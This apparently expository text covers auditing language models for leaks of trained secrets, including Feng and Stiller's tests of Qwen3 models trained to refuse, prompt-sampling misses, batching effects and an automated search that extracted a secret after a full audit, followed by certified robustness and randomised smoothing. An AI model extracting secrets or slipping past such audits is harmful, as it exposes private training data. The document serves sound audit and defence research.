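Two global layers with one head each are enough to make certification co-NP-complete again. The proof uses maximum cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that the number of links between the groups reaches a given target. The prompt assigns each point to a group. The first layer works out which links run between the groups, the second adds them up, and the model leaks if the total reaches the target. Each token now affects the terms for all of its point's links, so the certifier can't choose the best token for each position separately. The scores of leaking and safe prompts differ by a clear margin, so the difficulty doesn't come from tiny numerical differences. Large language models usually have many global layers.

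A developer can avoid the problem by adding a filter that runs the judge on every output and replaces each leak with fixed, harmless text. No prompt can then cause a leak, however complicated the model is, but the guarantee covers only outputs the judge flags as leaks.

### What 256 prompts miss

Feng and Stiller also measured how much an audit misses when it can't check every prompt. They trained fictitious 16-character secrets into two public language models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and trained the models to refuse requests for them. This gave 48 pairs, each matching a secret with a trained version of a model. For each secret, they split a request into four parts and wrote eight wordings of each part, which combine into 4,096 prompts. They ran every prompt with deterministic decoding, and in 30 of the 48 pairs the model leaked the secret on at least one prompt.

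The complete results make it possible to calculate what a smaller audit would have found. An auditor who picks 256 of the 4,096 prompts at random would, on average, find no leak in 41.06% of the 30 leaking pairs, or about 12 pairs. Most of these misses come from 13 pairs with at most seven leaking prompts each. The auditor would miss a pair with one leaking prompt 94% of the time and a pair with seven about 64% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding a pair's only leaking prompt, the auditor would have to check 3,892 of the 4,096 prompts.

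If an auditor tries 256 randomly chosen prompts out of a possible 4,096 and finds no leak, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 46 of the 4,096 leak. An auditor who can run the model but can't inspect how it works has to try all 4,096 to be certain that none leak.

Using the results of earlier checks to choose the next prompts didn't solve this problem. One such rule typically found 27.55% of a pair's leaking prompts within 256 checks, compared with 6.25% for random choice. But it found none in 43.33% of the leaking pairs, because it has nothing to guide its choices until a check finds the first leak.

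### What counts as the same model, and as a leak

Computers often process several prompts together in a batch, which changes the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. When Feng and Stiller ran the prompts in batches of eight, 31 pairs leaked instead of 30. The two ways of running the model produced 2,658 leaks in total, 342 of which occurred in only one. Running the prompts one at a time again, in the same order, reproduced every output exactly. A model's certificate may therefore hold on one computer set-up and fail on another, even with the same parameters.

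The test counts an output as a leak only if it contains all 16 characters of the secret, directly or in one standard encoding, so a model that printed 15 of them would pass. The test also requires a list of secrets, which a developer rarely has for ordinary training data. Passing it doesn't limit membership inference, in which an adversary tries to determine whether a record was in the training data and may need only the model's confidence to do so.

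Checking all 4,096 prompts doesn't rule out leaks on other prompts. In a separate experiment, an automated search using different prompts extracted a secret from a pair that had passed the complete check when prompts were run one at a time. Feng and Stiller didn't test whether the models in the 18 safe pairs still contained secrets, so an adversary with access to the parameters might recover some of the secrets.

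### Certifying answers to altered inputs

Researchers have worked longer on a similar problem with image classifiers. An attacker can often make a network give a different answer by changing a photograph too slightly for anyone to notice. Developers have trained networks to resist such changes, but many of these defences later failed against better attacks, as InstaHide did. *Certified robustness* is a proof that no alteration up to a stated size will change the network's answer for a given photograph.

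Exact proofs are hard for ordinary networks. Most of their artificial neurons are ReLUs, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. If the certifier knew which neurons were passing on their inputs, the rest of the calculation would be linear, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that the linear case reduces to linear programming, which computers solve efficiently. But n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the general problem is NP-complete, and *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) repaired flaws in the early proofs. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) showed that verification is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Networks with rounded numbers can be even harder to verify, according to *DNN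 Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023).

Faster methods give a cautious limit. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how to calculate one from a network's *Lipschitz constant* L, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. If the winning class leads the runner-up by a margin m, no input change shorter than m/(L√2) can alter the answer. (The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which are on a scale from 0 to 1.) Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper limit on L, but it is usually far too high. With 20 layers that each magnify changes at most twofold, the product is about a million, although the layers may never all magnify the same change.

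Designers can keep this limit tight by building every layer so that it never magnifies a change. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network gave the correct class for a photograph a lead of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 was enough to reverse it. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 for the same photograph. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to networks with over a billion parameters, but had to omit attention because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of other designs.

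The program that issues the certificates can also be wrong. Brau and colleagues describe a published certifier that certified a model as robust on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits. Tobler and colleagues found both flaws in the certifier's code and alterations within the certified distance that changed the model's answers.

### Adding noise to make a proof possible

*Randomised smoothing* replaces the classifier with one that is easier to analyse. The new classifier makes many copies of each photograph, adds independent Gaussian noise to every pixel value, classifies the copies with the original network and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved how much a photograph can be altered without changing this classifier's answer (*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, 2019).

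Suppose there are two classes, the noise has standard deviation σ, and the network answers "cat" for a share p of the noisy copies. An alteration of length r moves the centre of the noise by r. Many different networks answer "cat" with probability p for the original photograph. The one that the alteration affects most has a straight boundary between the classes, at right angles to the direction of the alteration. Even this network still answers "cat" with probability

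Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The result is above one half, and "cat" remains the most common answer, as long as r < σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, the certified radius is 0.64. An attacker could use an alteration of that length to change one pixel value by 163 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or 1,000 of them by about 5 each.

The certifier has to estimate p from samples, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Sampling also limits the radius. With 10,000 noisy copies and an error probability of 0.1%, the settings in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), the radius can't exceed about 3.2σ even if all the copies get the same answer. But those 10,000 samples cover all of the infinitely many alterations within the radius. This is possible only because the certifier knows how the noise behaves. Feng and Stiller's auditor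 had to try every prompt because it knew nothing about how the model worked.

More noise increases the possible radius but makes the photographs harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues reported these results for ImageNet, choosing the best amount of noise for each radius:

| Length of the alteration | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
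| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Later versions, such as the one in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), first remove most of the noise with another network, which helps particularly with larger alterations.

### Certified and measured accuracy

Proofs and attacks can be compared only if they use the same kind of alteration. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench, a public ranking that tests networks with a standard set of four attacks. In its best-known test on CIFAR-10, an attack may change every pixel value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a network by Bartoldson and colleagues in first place. According to Brau and colleagues, this network was trained on 300 million artificial images and classifies 74% of the photographs correctly under attack.

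The best certified accuracy for the same alterations is much lower. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports small improvements for networks with ReLU neurons, but at this size of alteration these networks still have lower certified accuracy than SortNet, a specialised design from 2022 that reaches about 40%.

The 34-point difference is between two different networks, so it isn't simply due to a loose proof. Nobody has proved how many of the 74% would survive a better attack. SortNet's design makes proofs easy but makes it a weaker classifier, and it gets only about 55% of unaltered photographs right.

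Certificates from smoothing would not fill this gap directly. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, and changing each by 8 on the 0-to-255 scale gives an alteration of length 1.74 when the values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A certificate for a radius of 0.5 therefore doesn't cover the attacks on RobustBench.

### The parallel with private training

Smoothing grew out of differential privacy. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed it under the name PixelDP and proved the first guarantees with inequalities from differential privacy. Cohen and colleagues' proof gives a much larger radius for the same classifier, just as the moments accountant gave a much smaller ε for the same training run. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) returns to differential privacy and uses privacy accounting to add up an alteration's effects over many denoising steps.

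The proofs for smoothing and DP-SGD have the same structure. In smoothing, an alteration of length r moves the centre of a bell curve by r/σ standard deviations. In DP-SGD, clipping ensures that one record moves the centre by at most 1/σ standard deviations, with σ measured relative to the clipping length. Every later step only processes the noisy result, so the proofs need no facts about the network, which may have billions of parameters and any number of global attention layers. In both cases, the noise reduces accuracy.

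Béthune and colleagues design networks whose gradients can't exceed a known length, so private training doesn't need to clip them, and the developer can calculate how much noise to add before seeing any data.

A robustness certificate shows only that small changes to an input leave the answer the same, which does not guarantee privacy. A model that printed the same secret for every input would be perfectly robust. Such certificates would also be hard to extend to a whole set of prompts. Researchers have certified text classifiers against a small number of edits, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts, and replacing one token in a prompt can produce only about 500,000 of them.

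Unlike DP-SGD, smoothing can also be applied to a network that has already been trained. The certifier chooses how large a change to the input the noise must hide, so it doesn't matter how the network was trained. To protect privacy, the noise must instead hide how much one record changed the parameters, and ordinary training doesn't limit that change.
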